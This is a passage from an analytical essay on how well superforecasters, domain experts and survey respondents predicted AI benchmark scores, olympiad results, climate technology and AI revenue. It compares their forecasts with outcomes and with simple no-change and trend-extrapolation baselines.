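The gap between the groups is easier to trust than the size of either group's error, because both forecast the same four outcomes. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the experts' figures may come from only a few people. Hadshar reports that nine AI experts answered one of the tournament's other AI questions and five answered another, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each. If nine experts answered the MATH question, one person moving from 5% to 50% would raise the group's mean by five percentage points.

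Over all 38 questions, FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The AI specialists expected more change than the superforecasters, which helped them on these tests, but the same expectation did not help the experts who forecast climate technology.

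### The olympiad gold medal

The olympiad was the only one of the four outcomes that fell outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and they missed it by the widest margin. Three olympiads, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, were still to come when the forecasts closed. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by the last of them, which averages under 1% per contest. The experts' 8.6% averages about 3%.

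No AI had ever won a gold medal, but the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was lower than even a crude count of past failures would give. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next three trials is 3/(n + 4). This formula gives 2.3% only if n is about 126, and the olympiad has existed only since 1959. Even if every contest up to 2022 is counted as a failed attempt by AI, which is unrealistic for most of those years, the rule gives over 4%. The forecast was probably lower because of the superforecasters' judgment about olympiad mathematics itself and how far AI was from doing it, which is closer to the inside view than to the outside view.

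A forecaster in 2022 who had just watched MATH scores jump could reasonably have doubted that AI would solve olympiad problems within three years. OpenAI's announcement of its olympiad result, reprinted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, compares tests by how long a problem takes the best human competitors. A GSM8K word problem takes about a tenth of a minute, a MATH problem about one minute, a problem from the AIME (a harder American competition) about ten, and an olympiad problem about a hundred. MATH answers are also short and easy to check, whereas an olympiad solution is a proof that may run to several pages.

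Whether the 2025 result counts as "winning a gold medal" depends on how literally one reads the phrase. OpenAI tested its model on that year's problems under the rules for human contestants. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, worked from the official problem statements without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. These conditions meet the spirit of the question and are stricter than they had to be, since a skeptic might have expected the first gold to come from a system that used special software. But the company ran the test itself, and a model cannot be a contestant. FRI called the outcome gold-level performance and scored it as having happened. If an AI had to enter the contest and receive a medal, the event would not yet have happened, but few forecasters can have had that in mind.

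The exam also had some influence on when AI won a gold medal. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, argues that the five problems AI systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, showed that the set was unusually lopsided. With a more typical spread of difficulty, one of those five might have been out of reach, and the gold medal might have come a year later.

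This partly excuses the superforecasters' error on timing, but not on ability. If the five problems were no harder than what AI could already do, AI had the skill before July 2025. One easy exam therefore does not fully explain why their 2.3% forecast was low.

### The news that arrived during the tournament

The MATH forecasts show most clearly how the superforecasters' numbers moved. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022. A forecaster who knew about that score and still gave 55% as a near-upper limit would have had to expect almost no progress for two and a half years. The simpler explanation is that the forecast started from the old record of about 7%.

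In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt attributes the low figure to the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva. He takes this as a sign of miscalibrated intuitions, though he allows that they may have run short of time. The dates suggest that some also failed to look up a published result. He gives July as the median month for first-stage forecasts, so at least half of them came in after Minerva was public. The AI experts' first-stage forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt thinks they may have heard about Minerva in time.

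By the final stage, whose median month was October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably but were still below the experts, whose median for 2024 was 80% and whose 95th percentile was 95%. A year later, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts', so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been below 95%. The gap between their median and 95th percentile was also wider than the experts' 15 points, so their median must have been below 80%.

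Steinhardt's forecast for 2024, from about the same time, had nearly the same median as the experts', 80.7%, but a higher 95th percentile, 97.5%. He credits the higher 95th percentile to practice with calibration, since beginners usually make their 95% limits too tight. Metaculus resolved its own question at 94.8%, just below the experts' 95th percentile and well below his.

These figures are hard to reconcile with FRI's scoring. If the experts' 95th percentile was 95% and the result was 94.8%, they should have given a score that high a little over a 5% chance, but FRI reports 21.4%. FRI may have resolved its question on a lower score than Metaculus did, because the two had separate rules. The two figures may also combine individual forecasts differently. An average of everyone's probabilities includes the most optimistic forecasters, while a group's typical 95th percentile may not reflect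 them. If four experts each give a result a 5% chance and a fifth gives it 80%, the average is 20%, even though the typical expert gave it only 5%. Either way, the decimal places in FRI's table deserve little weight, but the order of the groups is the same under both accounts.

The superforecasters' final MMLU forecast was out of date even sooner. In August 2023, nine months after the tournament closed, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

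The superforecasters moved much closer to the experts on MATH, which was unusual in this tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views on the existential threats. The effect of the debate on the MATH forecasts cannot be separated from that of Minerva, but once someone pointed to Minerva's published score, the first-stage forecast was plainly too low.

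Discussion had a different effect on questions that no announcement could settle, such as when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine) along with three other tests. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median estimates for that date fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. The superforecasters' final median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters may have converged because they pooled what they knew or because they adopted one another's assumptions. Their record on the four AI outcomes makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

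### What participants wrote

Each team had to summarize its members' arguments in a written rationale, and Hadshar's two articles quote these rationales at length. If superforecasters went wrong by starting from base rates, one would expect them to describe that approach in the rationales.

The explicit appeals to base rates concern questions other than test scores. One team wrote that killing nearly everyone would be very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", and used similar words about a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity. Most of the quoted rationales come from questions about catastrophe, extinction or the arrival of general AI. Anyone who uses them to explain the MATH forecast has to assume that participants reasoned the same way about a school mathematics test as about those questions.

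Participants who expected advanced AI soon cited impressive recent progress, and others replied that this "anchors too much on the recent past" and neglects the longer view. Both sides relied on the record but disagreed about how much of it to use. In a field that is speeding up, a longer window gives a lower rate. Participants who expected slow progress also argued that current methods might stop improving with size, that training data could run short, that present trends might be unsustainable, and that returns might diminish, making the last part of the problem the hardest. Steinhardt discounted the trend on MATH for a reason similar to this last one, and it served him well in 2022, so the argument was not a bad one.

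One team discussed a trend, measured by Sevilla and colleagues, in the computing power used to train AI systems. The team thought that perhaps the strongest reason to expect the trend to continue to 2030 and beyond was a sudden drop in the cost of computing, caused by a new technology such as optical neural networks. In other words, it expected growth to slow unless something unusual sustained it. This is about the most explicit example in the rationales of trend damping, the habit of predicting less change than the recent trend implies.

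The superforecasters' numbers fit that attitude. FRI put their forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into a model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had used to estimate when enough computing power to train "transformative" AI would be attainable. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their forecasts differed substantially from Cotra's. According to Hadshar, Cotra's 2020 inputs gave about a 46% chance that this much computing power would be attainable by 2050, while the superforecasters' inputs gave about 20%. People who expect spending and efficiency to grow more slowly would also expect test scores to rise more slowly. Damping the trends in these inputs could therefore have lowered the benchmark forecasts, even if nobody consulted a base rate for benchmarks.

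A survey after the tournament gives weak evidence that base rates may have pulled superforecasters' estimates down. FRI asked 78 superforecasters for the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. Their median was 13%. Their median was only 3.8% for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. No year on record has come near such growth, so this question has an obvious and discouraging base rate, while the first has no obvious one. But growth of that size is also a more demanding outcome, which would be a good reason for a lower number, and the survey was unpaid. The superforecasters also didn't check their answers carefully against each other, since they gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, less than they gave for 2070.

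Several teams also appealed to the record of past forecasts, distrusting predictions of rapid progress because earlier ones had failed. One cited Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for bold timelines. Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and some participants thought Metaculus had an optimistic bias on AI. Hadshar lists these among the arguments for later dates.

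At least one participant drew on a different record, that of Steinhardt's Hypermind contest. In a rationale for the MATH question, this person called the contest's large miss "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This is the only quoted rationale that deals directly with one of the tests, and it supports a higher forecast. Steinhardt found other references to his blog among the final-stage forecasts.

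Both arguments use a base rate of past forecasting errors, but they reach opposite conclusions because they use different reference classes. Kurzweil and others had been predicting general AI, which has no agreed test and had repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. Steinhardt's forecasters had been predicting the score on a fixed set of problems one year ahead. The second class is closer to a question about MATH in 2024. But in October 2022 it consisted of one contest and two large misses that depended on the same kind of model, while the record of general AI predictions was longer and better known.

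All of this is thin evidence that superforecasters underpredicted test scores because they anchored on base rates. The teams wrote their rationales partly to persuade others, and prizes went to the persuasive ones. Each rationale combines the views of a whole group, so it doesn't show which argument moved a given forecaster or by how much. Hadshar sorts the arguments by whether they favor early or late dates, which doesn't show how any participant arrived at a starting number. The Good Judgment Project had asked its trained forecasters to tick a box for the principle behind each explanation. Similar records for the MATH question in both June and October would have distinguished forecasters who started from an old score from those who knew the new one and expected progress to slow.

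## Questions on which forecasters expected too much progress

The tournament's 38 resolved questions included some about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. On two of the questions about climate technology, both the superforecasters and the experts, who had given low odds to the MATH and olympiad results, expected far more progress than occurred.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

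Forecasters in the tournament predicted what a kilogram of renewable hydrogen would cost in 2024. Almost all hydrogen is made from fossil fuels, mostly by a process that releases carbon dioxide. Renewable hydrogen is made by splitting water with electricity from sources such as wind and sun, which avoids those emissions but costs more. Forecasters also predicted how much carbon dioxide direct air capture machines would extract from ordinary air that year. The outcomes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

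| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. For air capture, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the outcome of 0.01 million, and the experts' median was 60 times the outcome. The superforecasters missed by less on both questions because they expected less change than the experts did, the same tendency that had made them less accurate on the AI tests. They still expected air capture to grow very fast.

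The actual cost of hydrogen isn't known exactly. Columbia Business School puts it at about $4 to $12 per kilogram, a wide range because the technologies are young and the price of renewable electricity varies by country. The superforecasters' median is just inside that range and the experts' is just below it. Speed & Scale, a tracker of climate targets, uses data from the research firm BloombergNEF to give an average of $6.87 for 2025. That is also well above both medians, so the forecasts were too optimistic whichever estimate is used.

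Professional energy analysts had also expected too much. According to the International Energy Agency's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025*, the cost gap between renewable hydrogen and hydrogen from fossil fuels has widened recently, partly because companies built plants more slowly than expected and partly because of inflation. In 2024 the agency had already raised its estimates of future costs, and it expected only Chinese projects to produce renewable hydrogen for less than $2 per kilogram by 2030, according to Argus Media's *IEA raises 2030 renewable H2 cost estimates*. The agency's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* cut its estimate of how much low-emissions hydrogen the announced projects could produce by 2030 from 49 million tonnes a year to 37 million, and listed technical, regulatory and financial obstacles that continue to delay projects. Low-emissions hydrogen made up less than 1% of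 world hydrogen production in 2024.

A forecaster who counted announced plants and assumed that companies would build them on schedule would therefore have forecast too much progress. Kahneman's curriculum team made the same error when it trusted its own plan over the available record of similar teams. Tournament participants may have reasoned this way, though this is a guess. If they did, their climate misses came from using base rates too little.

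### Two simple rules that individuals did not beat

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles if individual scores follow a bell curve. The tournament's comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile.

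The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two algorithms that use no judgment. The no-change rule predicts that an event that has not happened yet will not happen. The trend-extrapolation rule assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule.

One reason is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Suppose a contest has 20 questions about rare events, and a well-calibrated forecaster gives each a 5% chance. If none of the events occurs, the forecaster's Brier penalties total 0.10, while the no-change rule, which gave each event a 0% chance, has no penalty. If exactly one occurs, the forecaster's total is 1.90 and the rule's is 2.00. When the events are independent, there is a 36% chance that none occurs, so a rule that treats unlikely events as impossible will often beat a forecaster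 whose probabilities are exactly right. A logarithmic score would give the rule an infinite penalty the first time a rare event occurred.

Many other questions concerned quantities that changed slowly and whose trends persisted. On such questions, adjusting a sound starting point for the details of the case may add more error than information. For example, the air capture industry is very unlikely to have been capturing much more than 0.01 million tonnes in 2022, so a no-change forecast would have been off by very little, compared with 0.31 million tonnes for the superforecasters and 0.59 million for the experts.

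Simple rules have been hard to beat in other fields too. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested the forecasts of Covid deaths that several teams submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the first two waves of the epidemic. No team beat a simple rule based on past values when forecasting one week ahead, but some did three and four weeks ahead, mostly in the first wave. This makes sense if knowing how an epidemic spreads becomes more useful than the latest numbers only after a few weeks. The tournament's AI questions covered about two years, so there was plenty of time for knowledge of the field to matter.

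### What the median forecast added

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Coroneo and colleagues similarly found that an equal-weight average of all available forecasts of Covid deaths was among the best performers.

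Combining forecasts reduces only the errors that people do not share. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a shared part b and an independent personal part with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An individual's expected squared error is b² + σ², and that of an average of n people is b² + σ²/n. If b is 1 and σ is 3, the expected squared error is 10 for an individual and 1.1 for an average of 80 people. If b is 3 and σ is 1, it is still 10 for an individual but 9.0 for the average. A median behaves in much the same way. On MATH and the olympiad, most participants' forecasts were too low, so most of the error was shared and combining the forecasts could not have removed much of it.

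The overall result also provides little evidence about who is right about the long run. Across the 38 questions, short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each of the long-run risks. People who worry most about AI were therefore not noticeably more accurate, even though AI moved faster than most participants expected.

### How the rules would have done on AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary ranks the two rules on all the questions together, so it doesn't show whether either rule beat the participants on the AI questions alone. Published numbers allow a rough check on two of those questions.

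For MATH, the no-change rule forecasts that the score at the end of 2024 will still be 50.3%, which Minerva reached in June 2022. If the outcome was close to 94.8%, where Metaculus resolved its own question, that forecast was about 44 points too low and the experts' median of 80% was about 15 points too low. The trend rule extends the earlier pace of 2.9 points a month for thirty more months, which gives 137%. Capped at 100%, its forecast would be only about 5 points too high.

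The trend rule's success here depends on when someone applies it. A day before Minerva appeared, both rules would have forecast about 7% for the end of 2024, worse than the superforecasters' first-stage numbers. When a record moves in jumps, the forecast also depends on how far back one measures the trend.

Neither rule would have predicted a gold medal at the olympiad, since there were no earlier medals to extrapolate from. On a yes-or-no question about gold by July 2025, a forecast of 0% gets a Brier penalty of 2.00, compared with 1.91 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 1.67 for the experts' 8.6%. A rule that forecasts 0% does worse than both groups, but the gap with the superforecasters is so small that a few questions about nuclear weapons where nothing happened would make up the difference.

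So the no-change rule probably did worse than the participants on the AI tests and better on many of the other questions. Its overall result depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with thirty AI benchmarks and eight questions about rare events might well have reversed the ranking.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A larger set of AI questions allows a better test of whether forecasters expect too little progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, which offered prize money for them. The 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of publications, and economic indicators, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. The figures below are for Metaculus' own combined forecast when each question closed, which usually drew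 on 25 to 100 people.

The test for bias uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles. They cluster at high percentiles if forecasters expect too little progress and at low percentiles if they expect too much.

| Set of questions | Result |
|---|---|
| All four kinds together | No evidence of bias in either direction |
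| Benchmark scores | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of publications | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators | Forecasts slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

Across all questions, results were evenly spread above and below the forecasts because benchmark results above the forecasts offset results below them on other questions. The difference between benchmarks and the other kinds of question was statistically significant, except perhaps for economic indicators, which showed no statistically significant bias at any conventional threshold.

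The results suggest that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention to it and its practical effects lag behind, though there are several reasons for caution. Some of the quantities other than test scores have little to do with AI. The questions on computing power relied on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the top machines did not contain graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI systems. The number of new papers in a subfield over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the subfield. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so they provide little evidence of how people forecast once those systems had changed expectations. Finally, nobody else had thoroughly checked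 the calculations when they appeared in 2023.

Earlier results did not show the same pattern. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. A Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias on its 34 resolved questions, which are too few to divide by subject. If benchmark scores do usually exceed forecasts, these question sets were too small or too mixed to show it.

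### Accuracy and the size of the misses

The forecasts in the tournament were not very informative. Metaculus scored them on a logarithmic scale where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range earns zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on the site. If the logarithms are natural, the typical tournament forecast put about twice as much probability density on the true answer as an even spread would, and the typical Metaculus forecast put almost nine times as much.

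About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. This is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast doesn't beat an even spread every time. For example, the sum of two dice has eleven possible values, and a forecaster who knows the exact odds gives more than one-eleventh only to the sums from 5 to 9. This forecaster therefore beats an even spread only when one of those sums comes up, which happens on 67% of rolls.

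The comparison with the rest of the site may also be unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. But forecasts in the tournament were not noticeably worse when the wait was about two years than when it was under a year, which weakens this explanation. Accuracy also did not improve with more forecasts or more forecasters on a question. It did in a larger sample of Metaculus questions, but 25 people may already be enough to gain most of the benefit.

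The largest misses were on computing power, economic indicators, and the best scores on text and image benchmarks, with no obvious common cause. None resembled the 2022 MATH question, where a paper published on the last day decided the result. Forecasts that were too high also missed badly, as the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

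That finding is hard to reconcile with an even spread of outcomes. If about half the outcomes fell below the median forecast, then more than a quarter of them fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the tenth expected from a calibrated forecaster. With only 69 questions, the test for bias may have been too weak to detect the excess. Either way, the Metaculus forecasters' distributions were also too narrow on the low side, and expecting too little of AI doesn't explain that error.

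### Whether forecasters underpredict technology in general

Forecasters expected too much progress in renewable hydrogen, air capture and supercomputers, and too much growth in publication counts. The Hypermind crowd had also overestimated how well image classifiers would withstand adversarial attacks. Forecasters' large underestimates were mostly of language models' test scores.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run are a counterexample to the idea that people underrate software and overrate things that someone has to build and pay for. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with the values in a model that Epoch AI built to estimate when AI might transform the economy.

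| Training runs of the largest AI systems | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |

The experts in this comparison include specialists in AI and other risks. Epoch AI's growth rates are model assumptions, so the second row shows a disagreement but not yet an error. The first row is stronger evidence of an error by the superforecasters, because their median for 2024 was well below Epoch AI's estimate of what one developer had already spent in 2023. Participants who forecast low spending argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years, that recent increases could not last, and that large companies were cutting costs.

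Spending on AI training and the speed of the world's supercomputers both measure computing power, but forecasters underestimated the first and overestimated the second. This may be because the boom in language models drove spending on AI training much more than it drove supercomputer speed. If so, forecasters missed one boom that affected several questions, rather than misjudging technology or hardware in general.

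We should also expect errors in both directions from forecasters who cannot tell in advance which technologies will take off. Suppose half of all new technologies stall and the other half improve by 10 units. Forecasting 5 units for each gives the smallest average squared error, but it is too high for those that stall and too low for those that improve. A forecaster who does this has no general bias toward slow or fast progress, and can fairly be faulted only for giving a narrow range around 5 that excludes the actual outcomes, 0 and 10.

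The Metaculus result challenges this defence because the benchmark questions, as a group, resolved above the forecasts, while the other questions resolved below them. Forecasters could have raised one set of forecasts and lowered the other if they had been able to tell the two groups apart beforehand, but the split appeared only after the questions had resolved. If the bias is lasting, results on new benchmark questions should be above the median forecast much more often than below it.

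## The AI Digest survey of 2025, where the median forecast was close

A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 is a small test of that prediction. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On four of the five benchmark questions, the result was above the median forecast, though only slightly on two of them. If results were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, four or more out of five would be above it about one time in five.

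### Who answered

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Lifland is the forecaster whose Hypermind prediction for MATH had been far too low. The organizers advertised on the social network X, through a mailing list and among their own contacts, and received responses from 421 people, who could skip any question.

According to Epoch AI's review of the results, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents saw at least a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The term means machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

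In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher reported scores on some of the tests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. The figures below are the median of each forecaster's median, across both groups.

### The five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it contains | Best score at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result for end of 2025 |
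|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software issues to fix | 55%, then 71.7% reported for o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% reported for o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

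On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The scores are not percentages, and a system that improves on the expert scores above 1.

Respondents expected large gains on all five tests, and large gains occurred. A no-change forecast would have been further off than the median on every test, even if it had started from o3's reported scores. The RE-Bench result may be too low, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and nobody had run the test on some other strong models.

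Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and nearly two in five did. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% over the five tests. These forecasters' ranges were therefore about the right width, unlike those of the Hypermind crowd on MATH and MMLU. The people who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

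### The uncertain OSWorld result

Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The company Simular (2025) announced the higher score on 16 December, about two weeks before the deadline.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues at Simular, 2025) explains the method. The system attempted each task ten times, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus then described what each attempt had changed on the computer, and GPT-5 compared the descriptions and chose one attempt. GPT-5 alone, with one attempt per task, succeeded on 62.6% of tasks, close to the median forecast.

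The survey's rules excluded scores where the automatic grader picks the best of several attempts, since the students who set the human baseline of about 72% had only one try. Simular's system complied because it chose among its attempts without seeing the grades. Another rule limited computing costs to what a human would earn for the same task, as quoted in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market tied to the survey question. The students took about two minutes per task, so the limit was low, and a single attempt with GPT-5 used about 35 calls to the model. Ten attempts may have exceeded the limit, but the organizers accepted the score.

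In July, XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, also revised it to fix about 300 reported problems (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). To keep scores comparable, the lab mostly changed the grading rather than the tasks. One trader on Manifold calculated that the revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 26–28% to almost 36% and lowered an OpenAI system's from 36% to about 31%. Lifland, who decided how the survey questions resolved, wrote on Manifold that scores on the original version should count, as best he could estimate them. The 72.6% probably comes from the revised version, since XLANG Lab replaced the old tasks in place.

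### The reasons respondents gave

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so Epoch AI's account of their reasoning relies on a small sample. On RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to extrapolate from earlier rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range. However, they didn't all use the same data, and their extrapolations differed. People who forecast more than 1.2 expected companies to train their models heavily on tasks of this kind, where feedback comes quickly. Some forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, probably because they had not considered that there was a maximum.

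The organizers told respondents that the best OSWorld score had been 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. Extrapolating from those two scores gives about 43% for the end of 2025 if the score rises linearly, and about 54% if its log-odds do. The median forecast was 60%, higher than both extrapolations but still below the actual score.

Other respondents reasoned from how hard a test was. On Cybench, several mentioned the difficulty of the tasks without extrapolating the trend, which Epoch AI thinks was one reason for the 20-point miss. Some also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny. On OSWorld, cautious respondents argued that language models are poor at interpreting screens, but a system can do much of the test without the graphical interface.

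Judgments of difficulty also led to forecasts that were too high. The review's author expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could handle both would score about 75%. In practice, a problem's level did not cleanly determine whether AI could solve it.

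Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to be nearly saturated. Some thought the coding tasks suited models trained to reason at length, and others noted that companies optimize for this benchmark specifically. Several forecast about 90%, arguing that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. These were good arguments, but the best score stopped at 80.9%, and Epoch AI could not say why. At least one of the models Epoch AI had tested had solved each of 87% of the problems. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single system would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

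### Outdated starting points

Respondents forecasting Cybench started from an outdated number. The organizers gave them 35% as the best score, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues did not know about that result while the survey was running. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the figure respondents were given. If they had added the same 27 points to 45%, the median would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

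On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from 55% and others from o3's reported 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the o3 score because it was the best of five attempts. Under their rules, the record had risen only to 62% by the end of December. Respondents who started from 71.7% therefore began almost ten points too high, which may help explain why the median forecast was too high.

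The FrontierMath forecast was close partly because of when people answered. Epoch AI puts the median forecast from before o3 "around 30%" below the result of 40.7%, and the median from afterwards "around 10%" above it. These must be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% exceeded the first median. The two groups therefore forecast roughly 10% and 50%, and neither was very close to the result. The combined median of 40% lay between them, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have changed it.

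The later group's starting point of 24% was probably too high. OpenAI had measured that score itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests produced the final result, had scored o3 at 18.7% at most. The earlier group had almost no past scores to use, because the benchmark was less than two months old.

### Optimism and accuracy

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, the first group's mean accuracy score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

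Optimism about AI progress helped forecasters on Cybench but hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, but they overestimated progress on their worst questions, which were SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two. The group's AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

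Ajeya Cotra, whose model of computing power was used in the 2022 tournament, came third in the survey. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3.

Being more optimistic about AI was therefore not enough to forecast well. But nearly all the respondents were optimistic, since 90% expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters had put a somewhat similar milestone at 2060, and the survey doesn't show how someone with their views would have scored. Someone with long timelines could also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, while doubting that the tests measure progress toward general intelligence.

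### Revenue and public concern

The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

Some people may have thought the question asked for total revenue for the year, which is lower than annualized revenue when a company is growing, but of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. The organizers had also supplied annualized figures, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading. Cotra did misread the question as asking for the full-year total, and forecast about $17 billion, but she thinks she got there by multiplying the figure she was given.

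That figure, $4.7 billion, was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct total gives $19.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion below the actual total. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure supplied, and applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains at most about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold during the year.

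The revenue figures shown to respondents supported a higher forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that growth rate, it would have reached $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, which gives $6.3 billion by the same method. The total is $24.5 billion, about four-fifths of the result. But OpenAI's revenue had barely risen between June and August 2024, and the company projected $11.6 billion for 2025, so respondents had some reason to expect slower growth.

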